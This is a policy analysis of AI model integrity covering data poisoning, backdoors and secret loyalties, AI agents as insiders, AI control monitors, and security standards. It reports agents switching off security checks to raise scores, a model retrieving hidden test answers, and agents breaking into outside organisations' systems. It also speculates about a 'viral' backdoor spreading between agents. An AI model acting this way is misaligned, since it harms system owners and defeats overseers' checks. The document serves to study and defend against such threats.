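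Unlike Thompson's change, the faulty instructions stayed in plain text, where anyone could read them, but the AI models reviewing them still let them through. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a committee of three AI reviewers examines each proposed change. With Qwen, all three endorsed switching off the check in every case, because doing so raised the score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a safer rule, but the committee only asked for simpler wording and the unsafe rule survived. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer that assessed only security. It approved the change in the first generation and objected in the second, after which the agent's answers on the ordinary tasks were safe.

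### The incidents of July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents at more than one company acted on real systems outside their authorised scope. OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's systems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

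These cases show that agents can break into systems they have no permission to enter, and that their developers' restrictions did not stop them. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent working on its code will stay within its assigned task. But both companies' disclosures concerned outside organisations, not an agent tampering with the training of a later model. Evidence of such tampering would have to link an agent to an unauthorised change in the later model's code, data or test results, and preferably show how the change affected the finished model.

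*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track AI subversion incidents, along with measures of how much research AI does. If companies published these counts, outsiders would not have to guess how common such incidents are from the ones that happen to become public. A count of zero would mean only that the company had found no incidents, so readers would also need to know how thoroughly it had looked.

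### Agents and human insiders

Security specialists already study people who misuse legitimate access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also works for an AI if "entity" replaces "person". They compare insiders by how deliberate their actions are, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide their actions, when they begin to betray trust, and what they can access.

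Agents work much faster than people, and in far greater numbers. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or about 370 a second. A dishonest engineer might make a handful of harmful changes before a colleague became suspicious, but a faulty agent could make thousands in the same time.

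The agents may also share faults, which weakens two-person approval. If the author and reviewer of a change are employees who each have an independent 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If they are instead copies of one model that has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is still 2%. The second approval then adds almost no protection against a compromised model, though it may still catch mistakes.

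Shared faults also help defenders. Once investigators find a problem in one copy, they know to suspect all the others, and the company can withdraw the whole version at once. The company can also test a model thousands of times before giving it any access, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Such testing may matter more for agents than screening does for people. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned after they joined. A fault from training exists before the agent starts work, although something the agent reads on the job could still mislead it.

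Deterrence works poorly on agents because they have no career or liberty to lose, whereas an employee considering sabotage risks dismissal and prison. A model with long-term goals might avoid actions that could lead its developer to retrain it, but the same motive could lead it to hide what it had done. The company can deter the people who assign tasks to agents if it can identify them.

### Controls on what agents can change

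Each agent should therefore have its own identity instead of using an engineer's account. The records can then show which model version made a change and who asked for it. If the company later finds a fault in a version, it can list everything that version changed. With shared accounts, it would also have to suspect all of the engineer's own work.

Under the principle of least privilege, an account gets only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. An agent that repairs the program for loading training data may need to read the data but has no reason to edit it. Read access can also undermine an evaluation. In early trials with Hyperagents, Roesner and Kohno found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recovered the hidden tests and model answers from the project's version history, which the designers had accidentally left accessible. As a result, the scores no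 longer measured what they were supposed to, even though nobody had tampered with the evaluation.

Tight permissions slow work down. Claude diagnosed the crashing training jobs quickly because the engineer gave it access to the cluster. A separate test cluster would have been safer but might not have reproduced the fault. Martin and Mercer observe that human insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Agents could easily do the same if engineers grant permissions for urgent repairs and forget to withdraw them.

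Another control is to review every change before merging it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The rest would have got through, even though presumably nobody had tried to hide them. Human review is more independent, but Anthropic says it has become a bottleneck. A company could reserve its human reviewers for the changes that matter most to a successor model, such as those to data filters, training code, evaluations and permissions.

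It could also use unrelated models as reviewers. McDanel proposes that several models write a solution to the same task and that each then judge how natural the others' code looks. For a solution c of |c| tokens, the judgement of model M is the average log probability it gives to each token, considering the tokens before it:

L(c, M) = (1/|c|) · Σ log P(token k | earlier tokens, M)

The company averages this value over all the models except the one that wrote the code, and chooses the solution with the highest average. A solution that only a compromised model would write should score badly. McDanel reports no experiments, and acknowledges that the malicious part must be fairly large compared with the whole for this to work. If five tokens in a 500-token solution each lower the log probability by 6, the average falls by only 0.06, which ordinary differences in style could easily hide. A missing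 security check might not lower it at all. The models must also be independent, which they may not be if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

Banerjee and Aarne add a last line of defence called AI control. Because a company may never be certain that a model is sound, AI control is meant to block harmful actions as they happen. According to Mint, an automated system at Anthropic checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total.

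Finally, agents should be able to add entries to the logs of their work but not change or delete them. This is difficult to guarantee if agents also write the software that keeps the logs and enforces the permissions, because they are then building their own controls. The developers of the programming language Go avoid a similar problem with their compiler. Cox explains that they always build it with an earlier release, never with itself, so anyone can repeat the whole chain from an old version written in C. An AI company could likewise use logging and permission software that people have written or fully reviewed, and require human approval before an agent changes it.

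## What security standards ask for

A customer cannot see whether an AI company requires two people to approve a change to its data filters, or whether an employee could erase its logs. Customers and governments therefore have to rely on laws, standards and the company's published commitments. Banerjee and Aarne claim that no framework does for integrity what RAND's report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues did for the theft of weights.

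*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 guides on AI to 258. One of their complaints is that the guides set many high-level goals but give few details on how to reach them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is one of two laws that bind some of the largest developers. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code's main security commitment covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft.

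California's SB 53 comes closer to addressing integrity. It requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification as well as transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders, but lets them choose the measures. The wording fits an intruder swapping the weights better than it fits data poisoning, where the company's own authorised training run changes the weights by training on poisoned web pages.

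The other documents are voluntary or still drafts.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic says its original policy of September 2023 promised stricter safeguards for more capable models, and gives misuse and the theft of weights as examples of what they should prevent. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also covers changes to models. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the language about tampering is in the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own.

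Security standards become stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model could help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic asks developers to prevent opportunistic theft of the weights, for instance by centrally controlling third-party applications and software updates. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic also asks them to prevent attackers from causing a catastrophe with modified weights. It expects this to require security roughly at SL4, a level that RAND designed to protect against theft.

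The most demanding recommendations apply once models can replace all of a company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says the argument must account for unauthorised changes to models, and that meeting this standard will probably require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". *A research agenda for secret loyalties* similarly recommends zero-trust control of executives.

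Anthropic promises to apply these recommendations to itself in one situation. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's own plan relies more on logs. The company intends to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI, and training data or processes that conflict with Claude's published constitution. These records would help investigators trace poisoned data to whoever added it. But a search finds a change after someone has made it, whereas two-person approval can prevent it. The AI systems may also overlook faults they share with the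 agents they monitor. The plan also draws on a roadmap of what Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments.

The CEO keeps considerable authority under this policy. Together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, the CEO decides whether each assessment of the company's risks is adequate. At least 200 employees see the full text, which makes it harder for a CEO to mislead outsiders about the models. An outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, requests one, or if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information.

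### The SL5 draft, clause by clause

The most detailed rules come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names integrity as an aim alongside confidentiality and availability. It also lists the data that goes into a model as an asset to protect, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor. Contributors included OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former CISO of Google DeepMind. Their involvement does not commit any of the companies to follow the standard, and contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

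Under the draft, a company trains its models and uses them internally on a network with no outside connection, and keeps the weights in smaller enclaves within that network. The rules add to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and use its clause numbers.

| Clause | What the company must do | Mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Require two people for privileged commands that it selects, especially those involving weights or their encryption keys | Both |
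| AC-4 and AC-4(15) | Hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening for poisoning clears it | Tampering |
| AC-4(9) | Have people review some or all of the data that the screening flags | Tampering |
| CM-7(5) | Run only tested and signed code next to the weights, and ban interactive coding there | Both |
| IA-3 and SI-7 | Use AI chips that can prove their identity and firmware and that reject unsigned code | Both |
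| PE-2(3) | Let only people with the highest internal clearance enter secure areas unescorted, with two present at all times | Both |
| SA-4 | Shield the racks that process the weights, so that nobody can read secrets from their radio emissions | Theft |
| Network boundary | Limit how much data can leave the enclaves, and move anything larger on encrypted physical media | Theft |

Under the screening rules, people review only what the automated system flags, so a poisoned document that it misses enters the network unread. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and list reliable detection as an open question. They also want the company to record which version of the detector checked which data, so that staff can rescan old data when detection improves, though a model may already have trained on poisoned data by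 then.

The company decides which commands count as privileged, so the two-person rule protects a data filter or a system prompt only if the company includes changes to it. The building rules also vary with the threat. A company that worries only about stolen weights and keys can apply a different, presumably smaller, set of requirements from one that also worries about sabotage.

The chip checks make it harder for an intruder to run altered software on the weights. They cover the chip's identity and code, but not the weights. Because the network is for training and internal use, a bank using the public service could not use the checks to find out which model answers its questions.

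The draft is less strict than RAND's advice for SL3 in one respect, because it has companies rescreen even the weights' custodians every 13 months instead of every six. Continuous monitoring may make up for the longer interval, since a warning sign can trigger an earlier check. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private screening can be good enough, and suggest that companies may need the government's help.

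This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Defences aimed specifically at misaligned AI will probably come in a later version.

### NIST and other guidance

The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks on AI systems but does not set requirements that a company could meet. Newer NIST projects deal with controls. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI and invited comments until 30 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), one of the profile's three parts covers risks to AI infrastructure, models and data pipelines.

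NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI in a series of overlays, each of which selects and adjusts controls for a particular use. ADTmag (2025) reported that NIST planned to release the first draft in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. After NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October, the page still offered only an outline from January. Of the five proposed overlays, the one for AI developers would be the most relevant to integrity at large AI companies. The October update renamed the project because a presidential order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

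NIST's January outline (2026) is for predictive AI, not for the companies that build large language models. NIST assumes that an organisation already has the controls in its "moderate" baseline. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) is for model developers and covers both the integrity and the confidentiality of unreleased weights. To protect both, it recommends general security standards, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the stricter "high-impact" baseline.

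In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published guidance on securing AI data. The agencies advise organisations to choose reliable sources, keep signed records of where data came from, and use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. These are concrete integrity measures, but they are hard to apply to data from the open web, where few authors sign their pages.

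The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix may go further. Open Security Architecture's comparison of the matrix with NIST's controls says that the matrix requires signed models, tamper detection for weights and checks on the integrity of inference. But the comparison lists these requirements under "Output Validation" and describes the previous control, "Input Validation", as being about API security, so it may have attached some descriptions to the wrong controls.

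ISO27001security, a specialist website, criticises the international standard on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090, for concentrating on deliberate attacks and giving too little attention to accidents and insider threats.

### A proposal for integrity levels

Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, write voluntary standards that cover integrity and confidentiality together, rather than a separate standard for integrity, so that companies do not face competing sets of rules. The standards would have three levels of integrity protection, against the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3 (cybercrime syndicates and insiders), SL4 (standard operations by leading state hacking groups) and SL5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states).

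NIST would write the standards in that order, leaving SL5 until the necessary technology is ready. They would include measures that Banerjee and Aarne also recommend to companies directly, such as data records, approval by several people and regular hash checks. Companies would also prove to users which model and system prompt were in use, and which document had guided the model's training.

The proposal doesn't assign these measures to levels, so a company can't yet tell how SL3 differs from SL4. A chief executive is also hard to place on a scale that ranks attackers mainly by money, staff and skill.

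The standards are one of four measures that Banerjee and Aarne recommend to the US government. Another is a programme of test attacks, in which intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems and private security firms would try to poison models. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose weaknesses in the defences of military networks and critical infrastructure. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

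The private firms would attack copies of a company's training systems, starting with full access and continuing with less in each round, to show how much protection is enough. Banerjee and Aarne concede that copies are less realistic than the real systems. They are also unsure how to test poisoning in pre-training, because a planted behaviour has to survive all later training. This is a serious limitation because web poisoning is the easiest attack for outsiders to attempt.

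Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies share information about threats. The White House's AI Action Plan had already proposed a similar centre for critical industries that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne would include the companies that build AI, and protect them from antitrust claims when they exchange details of poisoning attacks.

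The remaining measure is for agencies such as DARPA to recruit three programme managers for research on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts. The detection work would build on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors.

NIST's overlays partly match the proposed standards. But NIST began them in 2025, before Banerjee and Aarne published their report, and has so far only proposed the overlay for developers.

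People who work on preventing theft are also paying more attention to tampering. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme against "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the sabotage or poisoning of training runs among the most damaging threats to AI data centres.

### Five requirements compared

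| Document | Theft of weights | Data provenance | Verification of served weights | Change approval | Senior insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | Detailed measures at five levels | Outside its scope | Reference copies of the software that protects the weights | Two people for sensitive code | Regular rescreening of staff with access |
| Anthropic: own plan | At least its existing protections | Central logs, searched for suspect training data | No method in the policy's main table | Central logs of development work | Logs searched for suspicious insiders |
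| Anthropic: advice to the industry | Roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models | A strong case that nobody trained in dangerous goals | Protection against modified weights, with the method left open | Compartments and code review | Controls that include the CEO |
| Thiergart and colleagues | No outside connection, limits on outbound data | Staging and screening of outside data | Checks on chips and code | Two people for commands the company selects | Strictest screening, two people present |
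| Banerjee and Aarne: proposal | Covered together with integrity | Records of where data came from | Regular comparison with a signed hash | Approval by several people | Insider monitoring |

Banerjee and Aarne's claim is literally true of these documents, since none of them combines a map of integrity threats with several levels of protection and concrete guidance for each. But they understate how much guidance exists. They describe the SL5 Task Force's work as a standard for protecting weights, although the Task Force also tells companies in its draft to treat poisoned training data as malicious code. The security agencies give practical advice on data records in their 2025 guidance.

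Verifying served weights gets little attention outside Banerjee and Aarne's proposal, even though comparing a file with an approved hash is much easier than finding a backdoor. Only Anthropic names the chief executive as someone controls should restrain, and it does so in a recommendation it has not unconditionally agreed to follow.

### How well companies are protected now

AI companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) thought that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that perhaps a few had begun work on SL4, and that some were at a much lower level. She also cited a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design as a sign that even a company known for good security could fail to stop an insider.

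This is one expert's personal estimate and is more than a year old. It is also of little use for judging protection against tampering, because it uses RAND's levels.

Anthropic's published exclusions are firmer evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it had adopted for more dangerous models, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but it could do so without defending against any of these insiders, who are also among the people best placed to poison post-training data.

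Banerjee and Aarne judge that infrastructure protection, checks on data, checks on models and AI control all remain "significantly underdeveloped", with AI control the furthest behind. They do not expect commercial incentives alone to bring in enough funding for the necessary work.

Some of the missing protection depends on chip makers. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area of the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. The SL5 draft requires the AI chip to do this itself, so that an attacker who controls the host cannot interfere. Commercial chip makers' security designs also did not cover physical attacks. These protections take years to develop, so an AI company has to ask for them while the chips are being designed.

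## Arguments for and against putting integrity first

A company that devotes money and engineers to preventing tampering has fewer of both for preventing theft or building its next model. Arguing for integrity therefore means comparing it with other priorities, and its supporters make different comparisons. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention given its importance to national security, but they do not claim, as the security writer Bruce Schneier does, that it matters more than secrecy. Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, puts theft and tampering together at the top of AI policy without ranking one above the other.

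### The case for priority

Banerjee and Aarne first argue that companies already have enough incentive to prevent outages. They admit that companies have similar reputational reasons to prevent tampering, but tampering damages a company's reputation only if someone discovers it. Customers notice when a service is down, but a customer whose coding assistant has been altered to add occasional flaws sees only ordinary bugs. X users exposed the changes to Grok's prompt because the changes were crude.

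Customers notice outages, but not tampering or the theft of weights. This gives companies a reason to put availability ahead of integrity, but not to put confidentiality ahead of it. A better reason to expect companies to neglect integrity is that they lose their own valuable property when weights are stolen, while much of the harm from a subverted model falls on the people who use it.

Banerjee also argues that if a handful of coding agents write most of the code, subverting one of them could compromise software across the economy. By contrast, a foreign intelligence service that wants to exploit flaws in American software has to work on one codebase at a time, and defenders often fix the flaws first. Government is also exposed, as Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

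A hidden behaviour that affects many users is also easier to discover, as Banerjee concedes about his own scenario. He suggests that a "viral" backdoor might avoid this. If millions of agents run on the same model and exchange messages, one agent that encounters the trigger phrase could start a chain in which each agent passes it to others. The phrase could then be rare in testing but common after release. Banerjee says he has not fully thought this through. A phrase that spread this way would leave a trail in the agents' messages.

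A change to a model may also outlast that model. Banerjee considers secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat partly because a model could pass them on to its successors. A stolen model, by contrast, falls behind when the company builds a better one, so the thief has to steal again to keep up. The argument would be strong if models reliably inherited loyalties, but so far experiments have passed on only simple preferences through training data and faulty instructions through an agent's scaffolding.

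Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought gives a reason to start early. Research may show that defenders can win only if the company has recorded all its training data, so companies may need to build the recording systems well before the danger arises. This argument can be extended, because nobody can later recreate a record of what an insider secretly fed into a model. If that model has since produced data for its successors, the missing record affects them too. Davidson gives his original argument less weight than other reasons for doing research now. He thinks most of the current value lies in developing better detection techniques.

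### Schneier's wider meaning of integrity

In *Integrity in a World of AI*, Schneier calls integrity the most elusive of the three aims and the most important in a world of connected devices run by AI. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) says that trust in AI is a confidentiality problem but "much more an integrity problem".

SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that Schneier's reasoning is partly historical. The early web needed availability because the aim was to get everything online quickly. Today's web emphasises confidentiality, with encryption and access controls. AI agents make correctness more important because they act on the world, so corrupted data can lead a car to brake at the wrong distance or a power grid to respond wrongly. In an earlier essay, Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer add that people sometimes notice such errors, while an autonomous system may miss the warning signs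 and make the damage worse.

Schneier (2025), in *The Age of Integrity*, uses "integrity" broadly, counting honest mistakes as well as attacks. His examples include stickers that make a self-driving car misread a road sign and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, which involved no attacker. Under such a broad definition, it is easy to agree that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks and that integrity is the builder's biggest security problem, but this does not show that a company should spend more on preventing backdoors than on protecting its weights, a comparison he does not make. Clive Robinson, commenting on the essay, objects that integrity means only that data has not changed in transit, so false data that arrives unchanged still has it.

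### How many people work on the problem

Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has tried to count the people working on AI security. Chaver drew up a shortlist of five problems that she considers important and short of staff:

- securing the confidentiality and integrity of models
- controlling who may use models, to prevent misuse
- verifying what computing power is used for
- working safely with AI agents that nobody fully trusts
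- preventing and detecting "rogue deployments", meaning AI systems that run outside their developer's control

She lists confidentiality and integrity as a single item, so she does not rank one above the other. When she repeats the list later in the post, she mentions only the theft of weights and algorithms under that item.

Chaver listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. She arrived at about 120 people, or the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full-time.

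| Kind of work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Putting SL5 into practice, and regulation requiring high security | 30–40 |
| Filtering training data and recording its origin, and studying possible sabotage | 30–50 |
| Identity checks on users, and limits on misuse built into hardware | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres compute | 20–30 |
| Permissions and monitoring for AI agents | 5–15 |
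| Monitoring networks and computing use for rogue systems, and planning the response | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150, which fits her total. They show that the field is very small. If 40 to 60 full-time workers were spread evenly, each problem on the shortlist would have 8 to 12. By comparison, Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure. The ranges do not show that fewer people work on integrity than on preventing theft, since data provenance and sabotage have at least as many contributors as SL5, and SL5 work covers both aims.

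Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished research. The unpublished part could be large, because companies do much of their security work in private. Jeffrey Ladish (2024) says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Anthropic's security team alone had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. Chaver also excludes work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, which probably leaves out many of the people who look for backdoors in trained models.

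Other claims of neglect make different comparisons. In announcing *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought called such coups comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself "but much more neglected". This compares coups with AI takeover, so it can't show whether integrity is more neglected than theft.

The field may also be small because the problem is less serious, so Chaver's argument about leverage is a stronger reason to prioritise integrity than the small number of researchers. RAND's report on model weights became a voluntary industry standard, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it in their safety policies. Existing standards do not provide a framework for integrity, and a few researchers could presumably have a similar effect by writing one.

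Chaver also lists reasons not to work on AI security at all. A superintelligent system might bypass any protection, the work might cost too much, and other neglected fields might matter more. Better security could concentrate power or provoke a rival into attacking first. Most of these objections apply equally to preventing theft and preventing tampering, but the worry about concentrated power applies more to preventing theft. Guarding weights against outsiders strengthens whoever runs the company, while controls on secret changes restrain that person too.

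### The case for preventing theft first

Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, argues that states regularly steal technology its owners have tried hard to protect. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China stole many of the plans and used them to build a similar aircraft. It broke into less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the detailed personal forms people fill in to get a security clearance.

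A thief with the computers to run a stolen model can use it at once, and its safeguards offer little protection. Ladish's group removed the safety training from the openly available Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Ladish expects people who steal models to be unusually careless with them, because a careful actor would be less willing to steal one. Theft could therefore undo a company's good safety work even if its own model behaves well. Nobody can retrieve the weights afterwards, as RAND's examples of leaked models show.

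Companies were also far from being able to prevent the theft of model weights. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He reported RAND's suggestion that the research needed for SL5 might take five years, and guessed, though he was unsure, that reaching it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. These figures are old, but in May 2025 Thiergart said that companies still sometimes kept weights on their researchers' own hardware. Banerjee and Aarne also accept that companies have not fully implemented RAND's framework. States are known to want to steal weights, so a company that cannot yet stop them might reasonably finish its defences against theft before turning to integrity.

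Part of this case also supports work on tampering. The F-35 thieves got in through less secure contractors, and similar suppliers could deliver poisoned data to an AI company, so the same weakness exposes it to both theft and tampering. A foreign spy inside the company could also do either. Copying the weights is safer for the spy, because the copy remains useful even if the company later discovers the theft. Tampering fails once somebody finds it, but until then, unlike a stolen copy, it reaches customers' systems.

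The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that better protection against theft could encourage companies and states to race harder to build very advanced AI. If rivals can easily steal the winner's weights, winning the race brings only a short lead. Secure weights make that lead last longer, which gives companies and states more reason to compete for it. The post presents this only as a possibility. Protection against sabotage might have the same effect, since it also makes a lead safer.

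### Doubts about tampering

Banerjee and Aarne concede to sceptics that outsiders who poison web pages cannot control the result, that current models cannot scheme on anyone's behalf, and that states are unlikely to sabotage models at present.

Uncertain results matter less to an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt to poison a model has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 40% chance that at least one works. A state could try several companies and several generations of models. The state would still have to find out which attempt had worked before relying on the result, and testing the trigger might expose the attack.

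Davidson agrees that poisoning a model to give it a secret loyalty could be catastrophic only with much more capable AI. He compares research on poisoning to research on models that might scheme for their own ends, which also prepares for a later danger. Defenders need time to develop techniques and a forecast of when the danger will arrive. He thought testing from outside could probably still catch a secret loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest this was too optimistic for narrow loyalties, though these are also far less dangerous.

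Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is unlikely for now because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and AI is not yet central to developing weapons. They expect states to become more interested in sabotage as armed forces rely more on AI. The potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, though this is better evidence of the department's plans to use AI than of its current reliance on it.

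### Stuxnet and Operation Merlin as precedents

Banerjee finds few public examples of one state sabotaging another's technology programme. His two main examples are Stuxnet and Operation Merlin, which both targeted Iran's nuclear programme.

Stuxnet hid the damage to the centrifuges behind normal readings. An attacker who degraded a model and also altered its test scores would do much the same, so a company has to protect its tests as carefully as the model. The comparison is weaker in other ways. An engineer can use a separate instrument to check that a centrifuge is running at the correct speed, but nobody can specify the correct value of each weight. Stuxnet also reportedly cost around a billion dollars, according to Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, which is the most RAND allows for the strongest attacker on its scale. A state might spend that much to delay a nuclear weapon,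 but it would gain much less from making a chatbot slightly worse. Tampering can also cost far less than Stuxnet did, for example when an attacker poisons public web pages, so Stuxnet is not a guide to its cost in general.

In Operation Merlin, the CIA fed Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon. This is closer to data poisoning, because the victim takes in the material without a break-in. But weapons experts would probably study a design closely, while nobody reads most of a pre-training set. Banerjee apparently counts the operation as a success, but he gives no evidence that it set Iran back.

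Both were sabotage and did not make Iran's equipment or scientists work for the attacker, so they provide little evidence about backdoors in models or secret loyalties. The same is true of Triton, malicious software aimed at industrial control systems, which Banerjee and Aarne also cite. SolarWinds is a closer precedent for subversion, although the attackers mainly stole information.

Banerjee replies that the known cases may be a small share of the total, because victims prefer not to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to publicise one. That is plausible, but Ladish makes the same point about state hacking in general and has some evidence for it. He compares leaked records of the US National Security Agency with public disclosures and says that most of the agency's targets were never publicly identified as victims. Unreported cases therefore give no reason to rank tampering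 above theft. The public record supports Ladish on how often each happens, although it also shows that states will sabotage a programme they badly want to stop.

### Where secrecy and verification conflict

Some measures, such as access controls and secret data filters, serve both integrity and confidentiality, so a company does not have to choose between them. In other cases, checking for tampering means showing more people what the company wants to keep secret.

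The main example is outside auditing. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have the same limited access.

Giving auditors copies of a model's weights would help them find tampering, but it would also give thieves more copies to target. Suppose a company keeps its weights in three places, each with a 2% chance of a successful theft in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 6%. Four auditors with equally secure copies would raise it to 13%. But auditors might be less well defended, like the weaker partners the F-35 thieves looked for. If each auditor had a 5% chance of losing its copy, the overall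 chance of a theft would be 23%.

The company could instead let the auditors run their tests on its machines and take away only the results. But the auditors would then depend on the company to show them the right model, so they would need an independent way to compare its hash with that of the model in use. They would also want to run their own programs, which the company would have to review first under the SL5 draft's rules on code near the weights. The review would take time and give the company advance notice of the auditors' methods.

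Backups of the training data cause a similar conflict, since the company must guard every copy. It can store hashes in many places instead, because they reveal almost nothing about the data, but it cannot restore a damaged file from a hash.

Using several developers' models to check one another can also expose customers' secrets, because more companies' systems then process the same sensitive documents.

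Stricter security can create new insiders. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that a company may have to hire many more engineers to build its own secure tools, each of whom may be able to insert a vulnerability. Code review reduces this risk but does not remove it.

A developer might tamper with its own model to protect it. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* lists an interview with Allan Dafoe on backdooring your own AI to prevent theft. The idea is presumably that a stolen copy would fail or be identifiable as stolen. But the company would then release a model with a hidden trigger that an insider could misuse. Auditors who found a trigger would have to work out whether the company had authorised it, and telling them in advance would mean more people knew the secret.

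### The cost in slower work

Banerjee and Aarne say many integrity controls impose a "productivity tax" that stops companies from adopting them. Schneier and Ottenheimer add that the checks use computing power, a particular problem for systems that must respond in real time. They also say development teams may lack the expertise, and companies often put speed to market first. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that if a security team simply announced an SL5 system and told everyone to use it, staff would overwhelm the team with complaints that they could no longer do their jobs.

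Competition makes the cost of strong security harder to accept. Ladish argues that a company that pays for very strong security falls behind rivals that do not, so he wants governments involved. In *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, AI Lab Watch expects companies to abandon their current security plans and notes that all their safety policies explicitly allow this.

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that companies cannot protect AI from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees, and thinks weights are a particularly good thing to protect. This is an argument for preventing theft first, since that would disrupt less work. A company can restrict access to one set of files that few people need to read, whereas integrity controls affect everyone who edits training data, code or prompts.

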